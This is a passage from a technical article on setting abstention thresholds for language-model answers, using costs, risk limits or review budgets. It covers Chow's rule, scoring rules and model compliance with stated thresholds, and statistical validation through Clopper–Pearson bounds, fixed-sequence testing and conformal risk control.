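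It is less clear which parts of the combination matter. Qiu and colleagues removed the features one at a time and measured how well the system assigned the three labels, using macro-F1, an average score across the labels where 1 is perfect. Dropping disagreement, conflict or claim coverage made almost no difference, while dropping search uncertainty lowered the score from 0.895 to 0.837. But the search-uncertainty feature used scores produced while the benchmark was being built. When the researchers replaced these with scores from an ordinary keyword search, macro-F1 was 0.835, no better than without the feature. An operator should probably expect a result near 0.835, which is still well above the averaging rule's 0.652.

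The result also depends heavily on the kind of error. On a matched sample of the constructed examples, SURE-RAG outperformed GPT-4o used as a judge, by 0.895 to 0.728. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers with and without hallucinations, GPT-4o did better. The measure there was F1 for detecting unsafe answers, which combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of alarms that were right. GPT-4o scored 0.739 and SURE-RAG 0.334, below the best simple rule at 0.486. An operator who used the constructed examples to choose between the two scores would have picked the worse one for the natural answers.

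## Choosing the threshold from costs, a risk limit or a review budget

Once an operator has a score that ranks answers reasonably well, they can choose a threshold to limit the total cost of errors and abstentions, the error rate among released answers, or the number of answers that people have to check. In the running example, the first two aims lead to a threshold of 0.8 and the third to 0.7.

### Costs and Chow's rule

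Suppose a released error costs $C_E$, an abstention costs $C_A$, and releasing a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, releasing it costs $pC_E$ on average. The operator should therefore release it when

$$pC_E < C_A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{C_A}{C_E}.$$

This is Chow's rule. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual answers, so choosing the lower-cost option each time also minimizes the total. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 10 and 1 lead to the same decisions as costs of 500 and 50.

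In the company example, suppose an unsupported answer costs 10 if it reaches an employee and a review costs 1. If we assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes, the company should release answers with less than a 10% chance of being unsupported. The top two bands qualify, at 2% and 6%, but the third does not, at 12%. The threshold is therefore 0.8, which also gives the lowest total cost.

| Threshold | Unsupported answers released | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
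|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 80 | 600 | 680 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 380 | 250 | 630 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| none | 140 | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |

Reviewing every answer would cost 1,000, so a badly placed threshold can be worse than a modest one but still better than either extreme.

Chow's rule applies to the probability of error, so the operator has to calibrate the raw score first, or find the right raw threshold from labelled examples as in the table. The rule's threshold here is a 10% chance of error, or a 90% chance that the answer is supported. This assistant's scores understate that chance, so a raw threshold of 0.9 would send another 200 answers to review, 94% of them supported, and raise the total cost from 600 to 680.

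### Stating the threshold as a scoring rule

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same reasoning. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose such a rule for the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues would instead state a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right gains from answering when

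$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad q > t.$$

At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. This scoring matches the company's costs, because subtracting each cost from 1 gives 1 for a right answer, −9 for an unsupported one and 0 for a review. The thresholds 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 would give 320, 400, 370 and 100 points, so 0.8 is again the best.

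The scores can be rescaled or shifted without changing the confidence threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, multiply every score by $1-t$, so a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. Adding $t$ to each of these gives 1, 0 and $t$. Penalties are worth checking before reuse, because Kalai and colleagues' text gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, where their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 67%, not 75%.

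### What models do when told the threshold

If a model could follow such an instruction, the operator would hardly need a separate score. The evidence so far is discouraging. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. Some prompts stated a threshold and the reward for abstaining, and others stated no rule. Moon ran both kinds with and without a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained.

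| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line greatly changed the models' behaviour, but the value of the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less often under a stricter threshold. With the line, they abstained just as often under a lenient threshold as under a strict one, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were following a strict rule.

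A model that rated nearly all its answers below 50% would also abstain at every threshold, and this would be consistent with the rule. Moon therefore ran another test, in which the prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was right and the model only had to decide whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two of the larger models Moon tested scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But with the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on real questions by only about 3 percentage points.

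Prompt wording matters in larger models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models told to ask for help whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o tended to abstain too often. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions in a similar test when the stated threshold was only 10%.

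Frontier models seem to respond more to the threshold. In a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon summarises, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that never answered. Moon's own results cover only open models of up to 32 billion parameters answering short questions, so they don't rule out better compliance by other models or on other tasks.

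Training a model to follow the threshold has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. Terven and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gain. Training a separate model to judge whether an answer was right worked better. On TriviaQA, this method had average coverage of 30.9% and selective risk of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated version of Qwen3-14B's own confidence.

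Applying the threshold outside the model is safer, because raising it can then only reduce the number of answers released. The operator then needs labelled data to calibrate the score. Moon measured how much is needed, using OLMo 3 7B's own estimate that its answer was right and a threshold of 0.75. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3. The uncalibrated estimate scored −0.887 points per question. Calibration on 100 labelled questions raised this to −0.042, still slightly worse than never answering. With 200 questions the score was +0.023, and with 2,540 it was +0.036. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred labelled questions, at least when they resembled the test questions.

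### Accuracy and F1 contain a choice of costs

Many teams avoid the question of costs by choosing the threshold with the best value of a standard measure. Accuracy, in this setting, is the share of correct decisions, where a correct decision releases a supported answer or withholds an unsupported one. F1 measures how well the rule catches unsupported answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{unsupported answers withheld}}{\text{all answers withheld} + \text{all unsupported answers}}.$$

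In the running example, these measures and the company's costs select three different thresholds.

| Threshold | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.36 | 680 |
| 0.8 | 70.0% | 0.44 | **600** |
| 0.7 | 81.4% | **0.52** | 630 |
| 0.5 | **88.0%** | 0.50 | 900 |

Accuracy counts a released error and a needlessly withheld answer as equally bad. An operator who maximises accuracy will therefore release any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong, including those in the band where 28% of answers are unsupported. This results in a cost of 900 instead of 600.

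The costs implied by F1 are harder to see because they change with the quality of the score. Withholding another group of answers raises F1 only if the share of unsupported answers in the group is more than half the current F1. F1 at the best threshold here is 0.52, which puts the dividing line at 26%, so maximizing F1 means withholding the 28% band and releasing the 12% band. Chow's rule would do the same if an error cost about four times as much as a review. If the company bought a better score and F1 rose to 0.8, the dividing line would move to 40%, and the company would tolerate riskier individual answers even though errors would be just as harmful.

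Published results contain the same hidden choice. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABER, a system that produces one answer from the language model's memory and another from a retrieved document. It estimates the probability that each is right, and abstains if both estimates fall below a threshold. The paper's main score gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column recalculates the score with a penalty of 9 for each error, to match the company's ratio.

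| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | F1 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 53.4 | 38.4 | −144 |
| 0.40 | 70.5% | 18.8% | 70.3 | 44.0 | −62 |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 16.3% | 72.5 | 43.9 | −41 |
| 0.70 | 57.0% | 12.7% | 73.6 | 42.5 | −15 |
| 0.95 | 41.2% | 7.8% | 71.0 | 34.8 | +9 |

With a penalty of 1, the score peaks at a threshold between 0.40 and 0.50 on all four models tested, close to the 0.5 that the scoring rule implies. F1 peaks at 0.70 on three of them. Selective risk keeps falling up to the strictest threshold in the table, so minimising risk alone would mean choosing that threshold.

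Zhu and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.5, which they call "the natural midpoint". They find that the score changes by less than one point between 0.40 and 0.55, and conclude that operators need not adjust the threshold for each model. This is true if an error and a right answer carry equal weight, but Zhu and colleagues recommend abstention for high-stakes uses, where errors usually weigh more. With an error penalty of 9, the default scores −41 points per 100 questions, which is worse than refusing every question.

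### A limit on selective risk

An operator can also choose a target risk, $\alpha$, and use the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping selective risk at or below $\alpha$. The operator then doesn't have to estimate the cost of an error, and the limit is easy to state in a contract, such as "at most 5% of the answers released will be unsupported". At 5%, the running example requires a threshold of 0.8, because 0.7 exceeds the limit by one answer. These counts come from one labelled sample, and the true rate could be higher, so the operator also needs a confidence bound.

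Some limits are impossible to meet without withholding a great deal, however good the score. Let the base risk be $\mu$ and the coverage $c$. Released errors can make up at most $\alpha c$ of all answers. Withheld errors can make up at most $1-c$, which would require every withheld answer to be wrong. Together they must account for all the errors:

$$\mu \le \alpha c + (1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1-c \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

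In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) uses this bound to test whether a target is realistic before choosing a threshold. The test requires only an estimate of the base risk. In a task that involved finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, a 72-billion-parameter model had a base risk of 24%. With a risk limit of 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. Under the same limit, a 3-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 42% would have to withhold at least 35.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the average base risk was 80.4%, and a system would have to withhold at least 78.2%.

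To keep unsupported answers to 5% of those it releases, the company must withhold at least $(0.14-0.05)/0.95$, or 9.5%, of all answers. With perfect ranking, it could withhold 95 unsupported answers out of 1,000 and release the other 905, of which 45 would be unsupported. Its actual threshold withholds 400 of the 1,000.

| Target risk | Minimum withheld | Withheld by the assistant | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
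| 10% | 4.4% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 40% | 0.8 |
| 3% | 11.3% | 60% | 0.9 |
| 2% | 12.2% | 60% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 13.1% | 100% | none of the five |

Most of the gap between 9.5% and 40% comes from imperfect ranking, which mixes sound answers with the unsupported ones that the rule has to withhold. The rest comes from using only five thresholds. If the unsupported answers in the 0.7 to 0.8 band were spread evenly, the company could set a threshold just above 0.7, release about 142 more answers and stay within 5%. It would then withhold about 26%, and the remaining gap would be due to ranking.

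Kotte identifies another cause, which appears when outputs can be partly wrong. Suppose a system extracts seven fields from each invoice and always gets exactly one wrong. Every output then has the same loss, about 14%, so even a better ranking cannot produce a selection with an average loss of 5%.

Unlike Chow's rule, a risk limit also lets very safe answers offset very risky ones, because it restricts only the average risk over released answers. Suppose employees start asking another 1,000 easy questions, and the assistant answers them all correctly with scores above 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it would now release 1,900 answers, of which 80, or 4.2%, would be unsupported. The 5% limit would allow this, so the company could start releasing a band in which 28% of the answers are unsupported, even though those answers are no better than before. Chow's rule would keep the threshold at 0.8.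 An operator who uses a risk limit can guard against releasing such a band by also setting a maximum error rate for the lowest band released.

### A fixed number of reviews

The number of reviewers is often fixed. If the company can review 250 of every 1,000 answers, it should withhold the 250 with the lowest scores. This gives a threshold of 0.7 and a selective risk of 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit.

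Setting a threshold this way requires no labels. The operator collects scores from recent answers and finds the value below which a quarter of them fall. The scores don't need to be calibrated either, because calibration doesn't change the order of the answers.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested such a threshold on new data. After each token, their system estimates the probability that a model solving a mathematics problem will reach the right answer, and stops the model if the estimate is too low. They split their test problems in half at random, set the threshold on one half to produce a chosen abstention rate, and measured the rate on the other. They repeated this 20 times for each of five trained estimators. Across two models and two sets of problems, the measured rate differed from the chosen rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. For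 the company, that error would mean about 12 reviews more or fewer than planned. Both halves came from the same set of problems, so the result does not show how closely the rate would match if users began asking different questions.

The error rate can vary widely at the same abstention rate. When Davidov and colleagues made the system abstain on 90% of problems, Phi-3 got 99% of the remaining answers right on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but 64% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. An operator with a fixed review budget should therefore measure selective risk at the resulting threshold and decide whether it is acceptable.

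Davidov and colleagues also base the threshold on the value of the alternative. If a right answer is worth 1 and handing the problem to someone else is worth 0.7, the system should stop when its chance of success falls below 0.7. This is Chow's rule, and unlike a target abstention rate, it needs calibrated estimates of the chance of success.

Based on the table of costs, 150 reviews beyond the company's current budget would cover the 0.7 to 0.8 band and prevent 18 errors that would otherwise cost 180 in total. The company should pay for these reviews if each review costs less than 1.2. At a price of 1 per review, it would gain 30 overall and also meet the risk limit.

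### Two thresholds: release, review or refuse

A company that cannot afford more reviews can refuse some questions outright, telling the employee that the assistant has no reliable answer, instead of releasing the risky answers. This requires two thresholds. The system releases answers that score above the upper threshold, sends those between the two to a reviewer, and withholds those below the lower one.

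Let a review cost $C_R$, and let refusing a sound answer cost $C_F$ because the employee has to look elsewhere. Refusing an unsupported answer costs nothing in this simple version. For an answer with probability $p$ of being unsupported, the three options cost

$$\text{release: } pC_E, \qquad \text{review: } C_R, \qquad \text{refuse: } (1-p)C_F.$$

With $C_E = 10$, $C_R = 1$ and $C_F = 2$, the average costs per answer are as follows.

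| Score band | Unsupported | Release | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 2% | **0.20** | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 6% | **0.60** | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 12% | 1.20 | **1.00** | 1.76 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 28% | 2.80 | **1.00** | 1.44 |
| below 0.5 | 60% | 6.00 | 1.00 | **0.80** |

The upper threshold stays at 0.8 and the lower one is 0.5. The company reviews 300 answers and refuses 100, of which 40 are sound. Errors cost 200, reviews 300 and refusals 80, for a total of 580, compared with 600 for the single threshold.

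The larger benefit is that the company can meet both the review budget and the risk limit. With only 250 reviews available, it can raise the lower threshold slightly to refuse 150 answers instead of 100. It still releases only the top 600 without review, with a selective risk of 3.3%. If errors are spread evenly within the band that the new threshold divides, the total cost is about 602, compared with 630 for using the same 250 reviews under a single threshold.

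Release and refusal cost the same when $p = C_F/(C_E+C_F)$, which is 16.7% here, and at that point each costs 1.67. If a review costs more than this, it is never worthwhile, so the middle category disappears and the best single threshold is 0.7, with everything below it refused. This moves the upper threshold even though the costs of errors and refusals have not changed.

The result also depends on what a reviewer does with an unsupported answer. If the reviewer would find the right answer, refusing deprives the employee of it even when the assistant was wrong. Refusing then costs 2 in every band, so a review, which costs 1, is always better than refusing. Reviews cost more if reviewers miss errors or take days to reply, which makes both answering and refusing more attractive.

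### Who should set the costs

Every threshold implies a judgment about how many times worse an error is than an abstention, so whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, even if nobody discusses it. An engineer who maximises F1 makes it without knowing how a wrong answer affects an employee. A manager who pays for the reviewers but doesn't deal with errors has a reason to set the threshold too low. A legal department may have the opposite incentive, since it will hear about errors but not about the hours employees spend waiting. Someone responsible for both kinds of harm should choose the threshold, and the people who use the answers should have a say.

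An operator can at least ask what past errors in its application have cost, which partly answers the usual objection that nobody knows the costs. Kalai and colleagues make a version of this objection when they call penalties based on real harm impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. But they are discussing public benchmarks, which serve thousands of applications, and there they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. Costs can still vary within one application, since the same assistant may answer questions about parking and about dismissal, and an error about dismissal could cost far more. Separate thresholds for such categories would be better than one threshold based on an average cost.

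A rough range of costs is often enough to choose a threshold. The table shows the company's total cost if an error costs 5, 10 or 20 times as much as a review.

| Threshold | Error costs 5 | Error costs 10 | Error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 640 | 680 | **760** |
| 0.8 | 500 | **600** | 800 |
| 0.7 | **440** | 630 | 1,010 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 900 | 1,700 |

If the company believes only that the ratio is between 5 and 20, a threshold of 0.8 is a sensible choice. It costs at most 60 more than the best threshold for any ratio in that range, while 0.9 could cost 200 more and 0.7 could cost 250 more.

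The operator can also start from a threshold and work out which costs would justify it. With perfect reviews, 0.8 is the best of these thresholds if an error costs as much as 8.3 to 16.7 reviews, because 6% of answers in the lowest band released are unsupported, compared with 12% in the next band down. The range is 3.6 to 8.3 reviews for 0.7 and 16.7 to 50 for 0.9. People who cannot put a figure on the cost of an error can often say whether they would rather check eight more answers or let one more unsupported answer through, which is enough to decide between 0.7 and 0.8.

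## Validating the threshold on held-out data

At a threshold of 0.8, 20 of the 600 answers the company's assistant released were unsupported, which is within the 5% limit. But the limit is meant to hold for future answers, and these 600 are only a sample. Another 600 from the same assistant might include 14 unsupported answers, or 27. Validation uses a sample's counts to put an upper bound on the true error rate. The operator first chooses the target risk α, which is 5% here, and the failure probability δ, which is the chance of approving a threshold whose true selective risk is above α. The examples below also set δ at 5%.

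### Why the observed error rate is too optimistic

The simplest method is to lower the threshold as far as possible while the observed selective risk stays within the limit. Phillips and colleagues chose their thresholds this way. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a threshold releases 600 labelled answers with a true selective risk of 6%. On average, 36 of the answers will be unsupported, but about 17% of samples will contain 30 or fewer, and the threshold will appear to meet the limit. If the true risk is 5.5%, this happens about a third of the time.

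Trying several thresholds makes the problem worse, because the method keeps the most permissive one that passes and so favours thresholds that passed by chance. If the company tried five thresholds on five separate samples, and each had a true risk of 6%, at least one would pass 61% of the time. Thresholds tested on the same answers tend to pass or fail together, so the increase is smaller, but the method still favours thresholds that are too low.

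Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds on about 5,000 images and measured the error on another 5,000. For five of their six risk targets, the error was higher on the second set. At the 6% target, it rose from 5.26% to 5.72%. Smaller samples would usually give larger differences. Kotte found that thresholds set without a statistical bound gave a risk above the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

### Separate data for building, certifying and reporting

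An operator needs three sets of labelled answers: a development set for building the score, a calibration set for certifying a threshold, and a test set for reporting how that threshold performs. Building the score includes choosing the judge's prompt, fitting the calibration constants and picking candidate thresholds.

A score can fit the answers used to build it too closely. A score that had memorised the company's 1,000 labels would rank all 140 unsupported answers last and show no errors up to 86% coverage, but it would be useless on new questions. A more likely mistake is to try 20 judge prompts on the 1,000 answers, keep the one with the fewest errors above 0.8, and certify that threshold on the same answers. The bound doesn't account for choosing the best of 20 scores this way, because it only allows for chance in a single fixed score.

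*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what the operator must fix before drawing the certification sample: the score, any division into groups, the order for testing thresholds, and the population to sample from. Kotte's guarantee for combined scores likewise requires the weights to come from other data.

The guarantee does not depend on the test set, but the test set can reveal mistakes that the mathematics assumes are absent, such as a reversed score or a calibration question that was also in the development set. The team can use a test set this way only once, because if it adjusts the threshold after a poor result, the test set has become calibration data and the team needs a new one.

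The labelled answers must also be independent of one another. If 200 of the 1,000 were answers to rewordings of one question about parking, the sample would hold much less information than 1,000 independent answers. Rewordings of a question should at least all go in the same set, so that the test set does not repeat questions from the development set.

### An upper bound on the error rate

For a single threshold fixed in advance, the standard tool is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Let the threshold release $n$ calibration answers, of which $E$ are wrong. If the true selective risk is $u$, the probability of seeing $E$ errors or fewer is

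$$F(E;n,u)=\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}.$$

This probability falls as $u$ rises, and the upper bound $U$ is the value of $u$ at which the probability equals δ. If the true error rate were above $U$, the chance of seeing $E$ or fewer errors would be less than δ. The bound therefore falls below the true rate in at most a fraction δ of samples, for any model and any score. Most statistical software computes $U$ as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $E+1$ and $n-E$.

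The number of released answers also varies between samples, but this is not a problem. Each labelled answer is either withheld, released and right, or released and wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows that, once $n$ is known, the number of errors among the released answers follows the binomial formula above. The proof requires independent answers, although the paper states the result under a weaker condition, exchangeability. Exchangeability means only that the order of the examples carries no information.

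The table gives the bounds for the running example at δ = 5% and at δ = 1%, which is 5% divided equally among the five thresholds.

| Threshold | Unsupported / released | Observed risk | Upper bound, δ = 5% | Upper bound, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 / 400 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.8 | 20 / 600 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 38 / 750 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 80 / 900 | 8.9% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
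| none | 140 / 1,000 | 14.0% | 15.9% | 16.7% |

To check a limit, the operator doesn't have to solve for $U$. Priye and colleagues use the identity

$$U\le\alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F(E;n,\alpha)\le\delta.$$

If the true rate of unsupported answers at a threshold of 0.8 were exactly 5%, the probability of seeing 20 or fewer among 600 answers would be 3.2%. This probability is below 5%, so the threshold passes. With 21 unsupported answers, the probability would be 5.01% and the threshold would fail.

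### Testing several thresholds

The δ = 5% column is valid for any one threshold the company chose before looking at the labels. An operator who calculates all five bounds and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes has five chances of a false approval. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats this as multiple hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that its risk is above α. The operator calculates a p-value for each, which for right-or-wrong answers is $F(E;n,\alpha)$, and applies a procedure that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds that survive have risk at or below α, so the operator can choose among them by cost or coverage.

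The simplest such procedure, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ equally among the thresholds. With five thresholds, each must pass at 1%. The bound at a threshold of 0.8 rises to 5.5%, so only 0.9 passes and coverage falls from 60% to 40%. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin) used a correction of this kind to set a threshold for checking quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith.

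Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, normally from strict to permissive, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.9 passes at 3.6%, 0.8 passes at 4.8% and 0.7 fails at 6.6%. The company can therefore use 0.8, and it does not test 0.5, whatever the counts there.

This needs no correction because the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails. It can therefore approve an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first one in the order whose true risk is above α. Nobody knows which threshold that is, but it depends on the true risks and not on the sample, so the chance of passing it is at most δ.

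The first threshold should release enough answers to have a good chance of passing, and the operator has to choose it without looking at the calibration labels. Suppose the company began at 0.97, and that threshold released 40 answers, all supported. The upper bound would be 7.2%, because 40 answers are too few to show a rate below 5%, and the procedure would stop without approving any threshold.

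### Three published procedures

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), sorts the calibration examples by score and runs a binary search from the middle of the list. At each step it computes the Clopper–Pearson bound, then moves to a lower threshold if the bound is below the target and to a higher one if not. With $m$ examples it takes $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps and gives each an equal share of δ. The company's 1,000 answers require ten steps at 0.5% each. With that share, the bounds are 4.6% at a threshold of 0.9 and 5.7% at 0.8, so the search would probably end between the two. The printed algorithm returns the last threshold it tested and that threshold's bound, so the operator has to check that the bound is below the target.

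The paper's proof sketch treats each threshold in the search as if it were fixed, although the later ones depend on the labels through the earlier results. The published bounds for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, are also tighter than the formula gives. At a target error rate of 1%, the calibration half had an error rate of 0.79% at 78.2% coverage, or about 31 errors in 3,911 images. The paper reports a bound of 0.99% with δ = 0.1%, but Clopper–Pearson gives 1.3% at that δ, and 1.5% after dividing δ among the 13 steps. The threshold met the target on the test half, with an error rate of 0.92%, but the calibration counts do not support a guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%.

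Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, choose the most permissive threshold that passes at the full δ along with every stricter one. They say this needs no correction because risk is "typically non-decreasing" as the threshold becomes more permissive. A better justification is the fixed-sequence argument, which does not depend on the shape of the risk curve. Applied literally, though, the rule would approve nothing, because at a 5% limit a threshold that releases fewer than 59 answers fails even if all of them are correct. In practice the search has to start at a minimum number of released answers, which the operator should set in advance.

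The theorem and the algorithm in Dong and Shinnou's paper describe different versions of their method, CIC. The theorem's version tests each of $K$ thresholds, fixed in advance, at δ/$K$ and keeps the most permissive one that passes. This is the Bonferroni procedure, and it selects 0.9 in the running example. The algorithm tests every observed score at the full δ and continues after failures. On the company's data it would make up to 1,000 tests at 5% each, which the theorem does not cover, so anyone who implements CIC should follow the theorem.

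### Selective risk can rise with the threshold

A stricter threshold can raise selective risk. Raising the threshold never increases the number of released errors, but selective risk also depends on the number of released answers. Selective risk rises whenever the newly withheld answers have a lower error rate than those that remain. With the rival score from the first section, for example, it is 4.3% at a threshold of 0.8 and 5.0% at 0.9.

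Suppose the company used the rival score with a 6% limit. Fixed-sequence testing would start at 0.9 and stop there, because 20 errors in 400 give an upper bound of 7.2%. It would never reach 0.7, where 32 errors in 750 give a bound of 5.7%, which is within the limit. Bonferroni would not accept 0.7 either, because it lowers δ to 1%, which raises the bound there to 6.3%.

MAPIE's *plot split fixed sequence testing fwer method for precision control*, a documentation page for a Python library, describes a remedy that uses a separate data set to learn a good order for the thresholds, then tests them in that order on the calibration set. With the rival score, it might start at 0.7. According to the page, ordinary fixed-sequence testing "cannot be applied directly" to precision, the share of released answers that are right, because precision need not rise with the threshold. Kotte states that the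 guarantee does not require such a rise, and the argument about the first unsafe threshold supports Kotte. An uneven risk curve can make the ordinary procedure stop too early, but it does not raise the probability of approving an unsafe threshold above δ.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal risk control gives a different kind of guarantee. It requires a loss that never increases as the rule becomes stricter. For abstention, the natural choice is 1 for a wrong answer that the system releases and 0 for everything else, including withheld answers. With this loss, the method picks the most permissive threshold for which

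$$\frac{\text{released errors}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ is now the number of all calibration answers. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. In the running example, this gives 39/1,001, or 3.9%, at 0.7 and 8.1% at 0.5, so the method picks 0.7.

That threshold's observed selective risk of 5.1% does not contradict the method's result, because selective risk divides released errors by the number of released answers, while the method divides them by the number of questions. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts abstentions as zero loss, but describes the result as a limit on the risk of failure on accepted tasks. If a system accepts half its tasks and this loss averages 20% over all tasks, it fails on 40% of the tasks it accepts.

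The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expectation runs over both the calibration data and the new example. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true risk of 2%, and the other half to one with 8%. The average is 5%, so a 5% guarantee holds, but a company that calibrates once has an even chance of running at 8%. The procedures in *Learn then Test* instead limit the share of calibration sets that lead to a threshold with a true risk above α. Most operators calibrate once and use the result for months, so they need this second kind of guarantee, although it does not limit how far above α the risk can be in the unlucky cases.

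Conformal risk control cannot be applied to selective risk without changes. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that its rule can miss the target by almost the whole range of the loss unless the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. When a loss fails this condition, the paper replaces each example's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes this method and another that adjusts the average risk curve instead.

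For selective risk, the first version is safe but useless. If each released error counts 1 − α, each released right answer counts −α, and each withheld answer counts 0, then selective risk is at most α exactly when the average is zero or less. But the first version uses each answer's highest value at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. Every right answer is withheld at some stricter threshold, so it counts 0 and no longer offsets any errors. The average therefore cannot be negative, and once the allowance for the next answer is added, no threshold passes.

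### The counterexample to Linear Expectation Constraints

Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), a 2026 method, uses the same sum without the fallback. It tests every observed score as a threshold, keeps the most permissive one at which the sum is −1 or lower, and withholds every answer if none qualifies. At a 20% limit, each wrong answer adds 0.8 and each right one subtracts 0.2, so four right answers offset one wrong one.

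Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that this rule can break its own limit. In their counterexample, the most confident 10% of answers are right, the next 10% are wrong, the next 40% are right and the last 40% are wrong. The true selective risk goes up and down as coverage grows:

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 62.5% | 100% |
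|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True selective risk | 0% | 50% | 20% | 16.7% | 20% | 50% |

The error rate among released answers meets the 20% limit only when coverage is at most 12.5% or between 50% and 62.5%. With 25 calibration answers, a lucky sample can lead the rule to choose a threshold with coverage above 62.5%, or between 12.5% and 50%, where the error rate is too high. Wang, Ye and colleagues added up all 3,276 ways the 25 answers can fall into the four groups and found that, averaged over calibration sets, 20.8% of the released answers are wrong.

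The excess is small but exact, and it refutes the published guarantee. The original proof treats the next answer as interchangeable with the calibration answers, even though the rule fits the threshold to the calibration answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains when a step like this is sound. If the loss never increases as the rule becomes stricter, the threshold is stable, in the sense that leaving out one example cannot move it in a way that raises the loss. This stability gives the guarantee, but selective risk does not automatically provide it.

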